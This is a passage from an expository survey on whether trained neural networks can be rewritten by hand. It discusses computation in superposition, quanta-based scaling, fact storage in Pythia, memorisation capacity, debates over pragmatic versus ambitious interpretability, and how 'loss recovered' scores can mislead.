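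One neuron can calculate one AND, because ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when a and b are both 1. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so a network built this way needs 499,500 neurons to cover all of them. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each, and give every neuron a bias of −1:

- neuron = ReLU(number of active features in its subset − 1)
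- readout for "A and B" = average of all neurons whose subsets contain both A and B

Suppose that five neurons read both A and B, and that one of them also reads a third feature, C.

- **A and B are active.** Each of the five neurons gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average is 1, which is correct.
- **A and C are active.** The four neurons that don't read C give 1 − 1 = 0. The one that does gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average is 0.2, although the right answer is 0.

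If A, B and C are all active, the fifth neuron gives 2 and the average rises to 1.2. Counting anything above 0.5 as "yes" gives the right answer in all three cases. The false signal equals the share of the averaged neurons that also read C, which is roughly the probability that any neuron reads any given feature. Hänni and colleagues lower that probability as the layer gets wider, which shrinks the false signals, but they lower it slowly enough that every pair of features still has neurons in common.

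A neuron that reads 50 features takes part in 1,225 ANDs, so an accurate label for it would list all 1,225. The rule for the whole network still fits in two lines. A programmer could write it as a short program, as long as the program recorded which neuron reads which feature, because the readouts depend on that record.

Errors grow when many such layers are stacked. To reduce them, Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers, which push noisy values back towards 0 or 1. This doubles the number of layers.

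### How many neurons does sharing save?

The main results describe how the number of neurons grows as the number of features becomes very large. The table assumes that only a few features are active at once. It leaves out constant factors and, except where it shows them, logarithms:

| Task | Neurons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Store m features | log m | standard result |
| All pairwise ANDs of m features, each with its own input | a power of log m | Hänni and colleagues |
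| The same, with the inputs in superposition | √m | Hänni and colleagues |
| Any chosen list of k ANDs: enough | √k · log k | Adler and Shavit |
| Any chosen list of k ANDs: minimum | √(k · log k) | Adler and Shavit |

The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives a larger width, m^(2/3), for inputs in superposition. In the body, the one-layer theorem requires a width of √m, and m^(2/3) is the width for deep circuits with error correction.

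These formulas are a poor guide to networks of realistic size. The "power of log m" is the eighth, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one neuron per pair would take about 500 billion neurons. The formula also divides by the square of the permitted error, so allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies the 25 billion by 100 and makes the shared network larger than the simple one. The proof may be wasteful, and a real network might need far fewer neurons, but the bound doesn't show whether it would.

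The minimum comes from Adler and Shavit (2024), *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. They consider an architecture that must be able to compute any list of k ANDs when only its weights are changed. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to distinguish the lists. With 1,000 features, choosing one of the 499,500 pairs takes about 19 bits, so a list of 10,000 ANDs takes about 190,000 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, that is nearly 24,000 weights, or a square table with about 154 rows. The bound has a square root because n neurons connected to n others have n² weights between them. Adler and Shavit also prove a version for networks that make some errors.

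By the same count, a person writing by hand needs about 190,000 bits to specify an arbitrary list of 10,000 ANDs, whether as weights, a program or prose. A network with one neuron per AND would need the same list, so superposition doesn't cause this limit. The smaller widths that Hänni and colleagues achieved don't contradict it, because their networks compute the AND of every pair, which takes very few bits to describe. The curve circuit was also easier to describe because one rule about relative orientation replaced most of its weights.

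The minimum applies to an architecture that can handle a family of tasks, and a network for one task may be much smaller. The constructions use on-or-off features, while a language model may also have features that take a range of values or are active most of the time. Most importantly, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training would produce them.

### Does training produce shared codes?

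Small trained networks sometimes compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues found this in a toy model that calculates absolute values. Adler and Shavit report that one technique from their own construction, which sends inputs through overlapping channels for particular outputs, later appeared in small networks trained in the ordinary way. Three papers reached different conclusions about versions of the best-known test case, a network with 50 neurons and 100 features.

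Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built the original version to test a method for splitting up weights. It receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, few of them non-zero at any time, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. Each input enters a 1,000-dimensional residual stream along its own fixed random direction. The residual stream already carries x, so the 50 neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLUs. The obvious solution, which gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the other 50, has an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. The trained network did better. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might not be the same as computation in superposition.

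That caution was justified. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the random directions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of every input leaks into the readouts of the others. The neurons can lower the loss by cancelling some of this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the original task is equivalent to training a plain layer of neurons on these targets:

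- y = ReLU(x) + M·x

M is a table of the overlaps between inputs. With M set to zero, the trained network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. When a network trained with M was trained further without it, its loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution. Replacing M with other random tables of similar size restored the advantage, which grew with the size of the entries until they reached about 0.03.

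They also tried to write such a network by hand, setting the weights from a factorisation of M. It performed better than the obvious solution but worse than the trained network, and its weights were less sparse than the trained network's. So they explained where the advantage comes from, but not fully how the trained network obtains it. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs and have no error bars, but the effect of removing M is large and follows from the algebra.

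In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who was an author of all three papers, then removed the residual connection, so that only the ReLUs were left to compute, and changed the loss. With the usual loss, which averages the squares of the errors, the network still learned to produce 50 good outputs and ignore the other 50. They averaged the fourth powers instead. One error of 1 has the same total square as 25 errors of 0.2, but its fourth power is 25 times their total. The new loss therefore heavily penalizes ignoring a feature completely, and the trained network handled all 100 features about equally well.

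In this network, each feature strongly activates a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Input weights inside a codeword are about 0.34, and the others are about −0.02. The output weights are very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard way to undo a table of weights as nearly as possible. To test this reading of the weights, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the strongest output switched to the other feature. The network's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be because of interference, as the five-feature example suggests.

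Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then replaced the weights with three numbers: one value for weights inside a codeword, one for weights outside it and one scale for the output. This raised the loss by a factor of 1.13. The full description also includes a table of 5,000 yes-or-no entries that shows which neurons belong to which codeword. They had taken this table from the trained network.

They also designed new tables without using the trained one, which is more relevant to the hand-writing test. Their best design connected each feature to five neurons and each neuron to ten features. A program then repeatedly swapped connections to reduce how many neurons any two features shared. With three fitted numbers, this network had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, compared with 1.67 times without the swaps. Ignoring half of the features gave 28 times the trained network's loss.

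Because the loss uses fourth powers, these factors are larger than the increases in the underlying errors. If all errors grew by the same proportion, a factor of 1.12 would mean errors about 3% larger, and a factor of 28 would mean errors 2.3 times as large. The replacement still comes close to passing the hand-writing test for a network in superposition, since it uses a rule and three fitted numbers in place of 10,000 trained weights. Fitting those numbers is a form of training, but three numbers can contain little unexplained mechanism.

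Some of the remaining difference is systematic. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation in weights within codewords. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave every neuron the same number of codewords and fitted each weight freely, the weights still varied nearly as much, which the two researchers can't explain.

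In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on a different task, the all-pairs AND problem, and they learned a different code. The networks had 100 inputs, and usually 1,000 neurons and three inputs active at a time. Each trained neuron was connected to every input, whereas the construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to only a few. A neuron's weights were typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent order.

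For any two inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. If we ignore the other inputs and use a bias of 0.05, as Newgas does in his explanation, the groups give:

| Active inputs | Both weights 0.1 | First 0.1, second −0.25 | First −0.25, second 0.1 | Both −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
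| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying the result by four gives 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the many neurons in each group reduces the noise from other inputs. Networks used this arrangement even when they had enough neurons to give every AND its own. It broke down only when about ten or more inputs were active at once.

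Someone who understood the task perfectly and wrote the sparse construction would have a working network, but its mechanism would differ from the trained network's. Disabling one neuron in the hand-written network would damage only the ANDs that average over it, while disabling one in Newgas's network would slightly disturb all 4,950. As with the clock and the pizza, the writer has to look at the trained weights to find out which code they implement.

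### Work spread over layers and attention heads

Features can share neurons in more than one layer. Braun and colleagues also trained a version of their network with 25 neurons in each of two successive layers. For each input, the neurons that contributed most were spread across both layers.

This causes trouble for anyone who rewrites one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer adds 0.6·ReLU(x) to the residual stream and the second adds 0.4·ReLU(x). A researcher who sees that the first layer responds to positive x might conclude that it computes ReLU(x) and write a replacement that does. The network then returns 1.4·ReLU(x) instead of ReLU(x), because the second layer still adds 0.4·ReLU(x). The researcher has to know the total and how it is divided between the layers before writing either part.

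Attention heads can divide a job too. An attention layer usually contains several heads, which run side by side, and it adds their results together. Braun and colleagues cite earlier work on superposition across heads as one of the cases that are hard to handle with methods built around a single part of the network. An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose the right next word is "Paris" and the heads change the scores of two words:

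| | "Paris" | "London" |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Head 2 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +3 | 0 |

Whether a weight in one head is noise depends on what the other heads add to the output. Head 1 seems to promote Paris with some unwanted London mixed in. Someone rewriting it by hand might remove the London part to make the head easier to describe. But head 2 was cancelling that part, so the total for London drops from 0 to −1.

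Self-repair, in which a later part of the network compensates when an earlier part is damaged, is a further complication. Suppose part P normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a later part Q adds 0.5, but Q adds 2.5 when P's contribution is missing. Together they normally add 3.5. Removing P lowers the total by only 1, to 2.5, so an ablation makes P look a third as important as it is.

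Rewriting the parts one at a time can then go badly wrong. A hand-written P that contributes nothing still leaves a score of 2.5, which might pass as a rough success. A hand-written Q that always adds 0.5 gives a perfect 3.5 when paired with the original P. Together, the two rewritten parts score 0.5. Holding Q at its value from the intact network while testing P can catch this, because removing P then lowers the score by the full 3. The writer also has to test the rewritten parts together.

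Error correction could hide mistakes in a similar way, though it works on small disturbances and not on missing parts. If real networks compute in superposition, they probably need something like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues describe. As weak evidence of error correction, they cite follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which changes to the activations had little effect on the output until they passed a certain size. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions newer evidence, also from disturbing activations, that language models correct errors in particular features. This would help a hand-writer, because the original layers that follow might correct slightly wrong values. It would also make the results misleading, because a hand-written copy of the whole network has no original layers to correct its errors.

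### How much of the obstacle is finding the features?

Some networks with superposition can be written by hand. The three-feature model, the random-subset network and the designed codewords all have polysemantic neurons, and people wrote all three from short rules. A writer doesn't need to label each neuron if a rule assigns features to neurons and determines the readouts.

Matching the mistakes of a particular trained network is harder. Two features interfere when their directions or codewords overlap, so the choice of overlaps determines which inputs the network gets wrong. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's designed network makes errors of about the same size as the trained one, but on different combinations of inputs. To reproduce the trained network's errors, the writer would have to copy the trained table, and much of the network would then be a transcription. As with the comb effect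 in the curve detectors, the person running the test has to decide beforehand whether these mistakes count, and a safety researcher might well want a copy to reproduce them.

In all of these successes, the researchers chose the features themselves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran a nearly controlled comparison of how much this helps. They trained the same network with its 100 inputs entering along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, as in the original version. The table of input weights then had 50,000 entries, each of which could mix contributions from many features. Because they knew the random directions, they could convert the table back into weights from features to neurons. The mechanism they found was no more complicated than before, with the same codeword lengths, the same two typical values and the same factor of 1.13. Someone without the directions would first have had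 to find 100 of them in a 1,000-dimensional space, and would probably have seen no pattern in the weights until then.

Nobody has the full list of features for a language model. Researchers estimate features from activations or weights, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units out of a large set. This method assumes that each feature is a single direction, lies within one layer and is rarely active. The results are also hard to check. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Another study in the survey found that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those for a trained neuron.

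Hänni and colleagues prove that if a layer with random weights is wide enough, suitable readouts can recover every pairwise AND of its inputs. A researcher could therefore find "A and B" in a network that never uses it, and gain nothing by writing it into a copy. To show that a network uses a feature, the researcher has to change the feature and check that later calculations respond as predicted.

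Superposition seems to make a network harder to rewrite by hand mainly because it makes the features harder to find. Once the feature directions were known in the 50-neuron network, a short rule covered most of the rest. Finding the features can be hard even in a tiny network. For example, nobody has worked out the intermediate quantities that most of the densely connected neurons in ARC's 432-parameter network calculate together. Someone with a complete list of features would still have to work out the connections between them, and interference can add false connections to the measured weights.

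## How many small mechanisms would have to be written?

A full copy of a language model would have to include many mechanisms that are rarely useful. For example, a mechanism for recalling the capital of Burkina Faso helps with far fewer pages of text than one for continuing a numbered list. Each rare mechanism lowers the average loss only slightly, but a model may have an enormous number of them. How much work they add depends on how quickly usefulness falls from the common mechanisms to the rare ones.

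### A thousand times the work for half the loss

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a simple way to calculate this. (Eric Michaud later worked on MIPS, the method that turns small RNNs into Python programs.) They assume that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and the network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. If k is a quantum's place in that order, the share of predictions that need it follows a power law:

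- use of the k-th quantum = constant · k^−(a+1)

The number a sets how quickly use declines. With a = 0.5, the network needs the 100th quantum a thousandth as often as the first. With a = 0.1, it needs the 100th about 1/158 as often, so the rare quanta matter more.

Suppose also that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. The loss left after the first n quanta is then proportional to the combined use of all the missing ones. Adding up the power law from n + 1 onwards gives approximately:

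- loss left after n quanta = constant · n^−a

"Loss left" means the loss above a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. To halve it, the number of quanta has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/a), and to cut it tenfold, by a factor of 10^(1/a):

| a | To halve the remaining loss | To cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 10 billion times as many |

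The same formula gives the share of the original gap that remains at each stage:

| Quanta written | Gap left if a = 0.5 | Gap left if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.4% | 47% |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 24% |
| 1 billion | 0.002% | 12% |

Michaud and colleagues were explaining why larger networks perform better, but the same calculation applies to someone writing mechanisms by hand in order of usefulness. At one mechanism an hour and 2,000 hours a year, a million mechanisms would take 500 years of work. They would be more than enough for most purposes if a = 0.5, but would leave about a quarter of the gap if a = 0.1.

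A copy only has to match its original, which also has a limited number of quanta. If the original has a million and a = 0.1, a copy with the 1,000 most useful ones gets 69% of the original's improvement in loss. A copy can therefore score fairly well on average while missing 99.9% of the mechanisms.

### How good is the evidence for quanta?

The model works well on a task built to fit it. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd number of ones. Some puzzles were much more common than others, following the power law with a = 0.4. The networks learned each puzzle fairly suddenly, roughly from most to least common. Because they learned different puzzles at different times, the average loss fell smoothly.

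The pattern is less clear in language models. In the Pythia family, the loss fell as a power of model size with an exponent of 0.083, although the largest of the seven models didn't fit the trend. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, that exponent equals a, and halving the remaining loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta. But on most individual words, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. Michaud and colleagues suggest that several quanta help with each of these words. They also say that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

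They then looked for the quanta themselves. For each of 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model, they calculated the gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would improve that prediction. They grouped predictions with similar gradients, assuming that these relied on the same part of the network. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

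That is encouraging for a theory of scaling, but it hardly helps to estimate the work. An exponent of −1.24 means a = 0.24, so halving the loss takes 18 times as many quanta, not 4,200. Changing the exponent by up to 0.2 in either direction gives a multiple anywhere from 5 to about 33 million. The sample also contained only predictions that the model got right with high confidence, which contribute little to the average loss, so most of the long tail probably lies outside the sample.

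*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the loss formula, using models of five sizes trained on four amounts of text. Extra data helped large models more than small ones. The widely used Chinchilla law implies that it helps them equally, because the law adds separate terms for model size and data. A formula based on quanta allows for the difference, because parameters and data both limit how many quanta a model can learn. Its typical error was 0.0125, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla, despite having one fewer number to fit. A version with a softer transition between the two limits reduced the error to 0.0080.

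The softer formula's curve for very large models implies that a is about 0.14, so halving the remaining loss takes about 128 times as many quanta. But the largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters, and none saw more than 400 million different tokens. A formula can also fit the loss even if the model has no separate skills. Xu and colleagues mention another theory, developed at the same time, that leads to the same behaviour when either model size or data is unlimited.

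Other work disputes how networks learn quanta. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates the effect of more training steps. It proposes a rival model in which networks learn skills one after another, like falling dominoes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the quantization model and concludes that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. Neither change would matter much to someone rewriting a finished network. Two criticisms in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) matter more. It objects that the quanta researchers discover often don't correspond to skills anyone can interpret, and that the theory treats quanta as independent when some build on others.

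The writing could be easier if some skills build on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give the example of x⁸, which is hard for a network to learn directly but easy once it can square a number, because squaring x three times gives x⁸. A programmer would also write the squaring routine once and call it three times. If most rare skills are combinations of common ones, a million mechanisms might need far fewer than a million separate explanations.

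Michaud and colleagues suggested that researchers might one day translate quanta into something like code and run that instead of the network. Minniti and colleagues tried a version of this on a small transformer that turns numerals into English words, such as 346 into "three hundred forty six". From checkpoints saved during training, they identified 13 candidate quanta and fitted a new model built around them. It had 35.7% as many parameters as the original and predicted the same next word 84.7% of the time. The new model's output came from 39 small units, of which about six were active on a typical word. For 23 of the 39 units, one or two simple properties, such as the previous word, predicted fairly well when the unit would be active.

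A computer fitted this rewriting, so it doesn't pass the hand-writing test. It also disagreed with the original on about one word in seven, even though the task's rules fit in a short program. Minniti and colleagues wrote such a program too, used it to lay out a network of 20 quanta, and then trained the network's weights. That network named 97.8% of numbers correctly, compared with 84.2% for a transformer of similar size. Like ARC's hand-built networks, it was a better solution rather than a copy. The team hasn't tried the method on ordinary text.

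### Looking up an athlete's sport

Shared routines help little with facts. Michael Jordan played basketball, Michael Phelps swam and Jordan Spieth plays golf, and nobody could deduce these sports from the names. A network has to store each fact separately, which makes facts the clearest case of the long tail of small mechanisms.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how the language model Pythia 2.8B performs the narrow task of recalling which sport an athlete plays. They used about 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Attention in the first layers gathers the parts of a name at its last token. Several MLP layers then turn the name into a direction that represents the sport, and later attention heads read it. Nanda and colleagues ran five of these MLP layers on their own, with the sum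 of the name's token vectors as input. On a filtered set of athletes, these layers still found the right sport 86% of the time.

Nanda and colleagues knew the inputs, the outputs and which layers turned one into the other. Those layers behave like a table with one row per athlete, but the researchers couldn't find the rows. If each neuron recognised one full name and added the right sport, a person could write the layers one neuron at a time. Experiments ruled out the simplest version of this idea. Another possibility was that the earlier layers scramble names into well-separated codes, which later layers look up, but the evidence for that was mixed. The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed at the ambitious version of their goal.

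Their proposed explanation is that a network memorising unrelated facts doesn't need meaningful steps between the name and the sport, so any arrangement of neurons that gives the right answers will do. Addition is different because the carry is a meaningful intermediate step. A network that memorises facts might even use a coincidence between two facts to store one of them, as people do with mnemonics. On this view, it is reasonable to treat the layers as a table and study only their inputs and outputs, but doing so gives up on matching the mechanism in between.

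Later work on other facts also supports the idea of shared storage. Several neurons usually contribute to recalling one kind of fact, and the same neuron can help recall several kinds. Switching off the neurons for one kind sometimes improves recall of another, which suggests interference. Models also add up several independent contributions to an answer, each of which may be insufficient alone.

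A person can easily build a network that stores the same facts. One neuron per athlete is enough, if it calculates the AND of the two names:

- neuron = ReLU(first name is Michael + last name is Jordan − 1)

The neuron's output weight points to basketball. A short program could read a list of 1,500 athletes and create a similar neuron for each. Choosing among three sports takes at most 1.6 bits per athlete, so all the answers fit in about 300 bytes, not counting the names. The five layers of Pythia contain about 50,000 neurons, but they have to store much more than sports.

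*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a more compact design. One part of the MLP turns each input into a short code, and another turns the code into the answer. Explicit formulas give the weights. The number of facts stored per parameter scales with MLP size in the same way as in trained MLPs. In a small demonstration, replacing the whole MLP of a one-layer transformer changed the facts the transformer recalled. The designs that held the most facts were harder for the surrounding transformer to use.

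Such a network could match the original model's behaviour on a list of facts. It wouldn't explain how the five layers of Pythia find an athlete's sport, any more than a hand-written adder explains a trained one. If the original model wrongly assigns a baseball player to basketball, the writer can discover that only by running the model, because an encyclopedia lists the correct sport.

### How long is the shortest complete rewriting?

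In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much a transformer can memorise by training models on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The improvement over chance gives the number of bits it has stored. As the researchers added more sequences, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

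By that measure, a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At one byte per character, 3,000 characters per page and 500 pages per book, that fills 300 books. A model with 100 billion parameters would fill 30,000. These books would be unreadable, because every character would have to carry a full eight bits of information. Ordinary English carries only about one bit per character, so readable versions would be roughly eight times as long. Weights usually take 16 bits each, so even the densest rewriting of a full model would be more than a fifth as long as the file it replaces.

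The estimate assumes that the model has used all its storage capacity and that its contents have no patterns that would shorten them. Random sequences satisfy both conditions by design. Ordinary text does contain patterns, and Morris and colleagues found that models trained on enough of it memorise less of each passage and rely more on what passages have in common. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also comes from smaller models, so applying it to the largest ones is an extrapolation. A hand-written version could also refer to existing books instead of repeating them, provided it has access to them.

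The number is therefore a rough guide to the minimum length of a complete reimplementation of a full model, not a proven minimum for every model. It also measures only the length of the memorised contents, and even a perfect list of those would not explain how the network finds an entry or combines two of them.

### Does anyone have to read all of it?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object mainly that it may be impossible to compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They compare neural networks to other complex systems, such as the weather, whose behaviour depends on many interacting parts. They would rather work from the top down, studying patterns across a network's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, without first explaining every neuron.

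The storage figures support them on one point, since 300 books of unrelated facts cannot be shortened. But a person can understand a table without understanding each entry, just as someone who writes a telephone directory program knows how it works without knowing any of the numbers in it. A hand-writer could likewise write the lookup rule and fill the table automatically, as with the 1,500 athletes. A short rule and a table of connections were also enough for the 50-neuron network with shared codewords.

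This reply works only if the rule and the table can be separated. In Pythia's five layers, Nanda and colleagues knew what the table should contain but couldn't find the rule for reading it. Much of what a language model has learned also falls between clean rules and isolated facts. English past tenses, for example, include a general rule, small families such as "sing" and "ring", and exceptions such as "went". A table could also hide what a safety researcher is looking for, such as an unusual response to one rare phrase.

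Length also isn't the only obstacle. ARC failed to fully understand the 432-parameter network, even though it has no large store of facts, its weights fit on one page, and its task can be described in one sentence. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection would apply to a large language model even if researchers could fully understand every network of that size, but it doesn't explain why they can't.

Another reply is that machines could write the mechanisms. At one cent each, ten billion would cost $100 million, which a large company could afford, but nobody could read them all. A person could check a random sample, which might give a good estimate of how often the descriptions were wrong but would probably miss a single harmful mechanism among ten billion. The hand-writing test would then measure whether the machine's descriptions are good enough to rebuild the network rather than whether a person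 understands the network.

### Is a partial rewriting worth having?

In December 2025, researchers disagreed publicly about how much of a network they should explain. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. After disappointing progress, the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It wanted to judge its methods by measurable results on concrete tasks. By that standard, a rewriting of 1,000 mechanisms is worth having if it helps with such a task more than a simpler method would, however many others it omits.

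Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He defended full understanding as a goal and argued that the field was making progress, with circuits becoming simpler and more faithful to the original. His example was transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain. He also expected real understanding to hold up better in new situations than techniques adopted because they work on today's tests. On this view, a partial rewriting is valuable mainly as a step towards a complete one, and the part it leaves out shows how much work remains.

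They disagree partly because they want to make different claims. A rewritten mechanism that passes the right interventions is good evidence that the original contains that mechanism, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. That is often enough to fix a particular fault. It is no evidence that the original contains nothing else, so someone who wants to rule out a hidden, rarely used mechanism has to write the whole tail. If a is anywhere near 0.1, people can't do that by hand, so the pragmatic team is right about what anyone can achieve with today's models. Gao is right that a partial account can't rule out hidden mechanisms.

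ARC released its tiny networks after this debate and criticized the ambitious side. It thinks researchers on that side have put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks in ARC's collection, so ARC considers fully understanding its networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models.

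## What does a "loss recovered" score say about how much has been rewritten?

Nobody has a list of a language model's mechanisms, so nobody can count how many a partial rewriting leaves out. Researchers usually put the rewritten part into the original model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They often report the result as a percentage called loss recovered, which can be close to 100 even when the rewriting has done a lot of damage.

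### One rewriting, two scores

The score combines three losses measured on the same text. The first is the original model's, the second is the loss with the rewritten part in place, and the third is the loss when researchers ablate that part, replacing its output with something uninformative:

- loss recovered = (ablated loss − rewritten loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0% means that the rewriting is no better than the ablation. In an invented example, the original loss is 3.2 and the loss after rewriting is 3.54. If setting the part's output to zero raises the loss to 10, the score is (10 − 3.54)/(10 − 3.2), or 95%. Replacing the output with its average might raise the loss only to 4.2, and the score would then be (4.2 − 3.54)/(4.2 − 3.2), or 66%.

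The rewriting is the same in both cases. It adds 0.34 to the loss, which means the model typically assigns the right token about 71% of the probability it did before. The scores differ because replacing the output with zero does much more damage than replacing it with its average. A model that guessed equally among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8, so a loss of 10 means that almost nothing in the model still works. The average, by contrast, keeps the inputs to later layers in their usual range.

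The score also depends on where the ablation is made. Setting the whole residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers calculated, while removing one MLP layer leaves the rest of the stream intact. A score of 95% is therefore much easier to get in the first case. As Shi and colleagues note, scores based on zero outputs aren't comparable with scores based on average outputs, but researchers continue to use both. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets the output to zero, and also divides the rise in loss from the reconstruction by the rise from the ablation, so a lower number is better and the rewriting in the example would score 5%.

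### Turning loss into training compute

Leo Gao, who later defended full understanding as a goal, had already criticized the zero baseline. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), he and his colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on one point in GPT-4's residual stream. When they replaced the stream at that point with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the loss recovered score was 98.2%, but the loss was the same as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

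Both numbers can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In another invented example, a model's loss is 1.5 above the floor, and this excess is proportional to compute^(−0.05). Training with a tenth of the compute multiplies the excess by 1.12, which raises the loss by only 0.18. The rise of 0.34 in the earlier example, which scored 95%, would correspond to training with about a sixtieth of the compute.

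This conversion requires knowing how a model's loss depends on compute, which developers often don't publish. The research group EleutherAI tested an autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B but had no loss curves for that model, so it could only guess that the equivalent compute was significantly lower.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives newer figures for nine models, as raw increases in loss ranging from 0.08 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.24 for Pythia-6.9B. Four of the nine are Pythia models, which were all trained on the same amount of text. Their training compute is therefore roughly proportional to their size, so an increase in loss can be roughly converted into an equivalent cut in compute. With the autoencoder in place, the loss of Pythia-6.9B rises from 2.97 to 3.20, slightly worse than the 3.19 of an unmodified Pythia-1.4B. The autoencoder raises the loss about as much as cutting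 the training compute to a fifth would. This was the worst of the nine results. With autoencoders in place, the 1.4B and 160M models still had much lower loss than the next smaller Pythia model in the comparison.

Even a perfect result wouldn't mean that anyone had rewritten a calculation, because the original weights still do all the calculations before and after the autoencoder. The compute figure measures how much useful information the reconstruction loses at one point in the network. Two models with the same loss also get the same compute figure, although they may be good at different things.

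### Why errors can build up

Researchers usually test each replacement inside an otherwise intact model, where it receives the original model's activations. A complete rewriting replaces every layer, so each replacement after the first receives the output of earlier replacements, including their errors.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and replacing any one of them raises the loss by 0.05. If the increases add up, replacing all of them raises the loss by 1.6, and the right word typically gets a fifth of its former probability. The true total could be higher or lower. If the layers make errors of equal size in unrelated directions, the combined error in the residual stream is about 5.7 times as large as one layer's error, because independent errors grow with the square root of their number. It is 32 times as large if the errors all point the same way. Later layers might also correct small errors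 or amplify them, and a rewritten layer may behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those its writer considered.

Scores for single layers therefore can't be multiplied or averaged into a score for the whole network. Circuit-tracing methods replace the layers together, but they keep a separate correction for the replacements' errors. Shi and colleagues report that in one study, removing these corrections from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

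### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 paper from the AI safety group Redwood Research, already used loss recovered in a stricter test. It proposed testing an explanation on the original network, without writing a new network. An explanation implies that certain activations could be swapped for others without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers make those swaps and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

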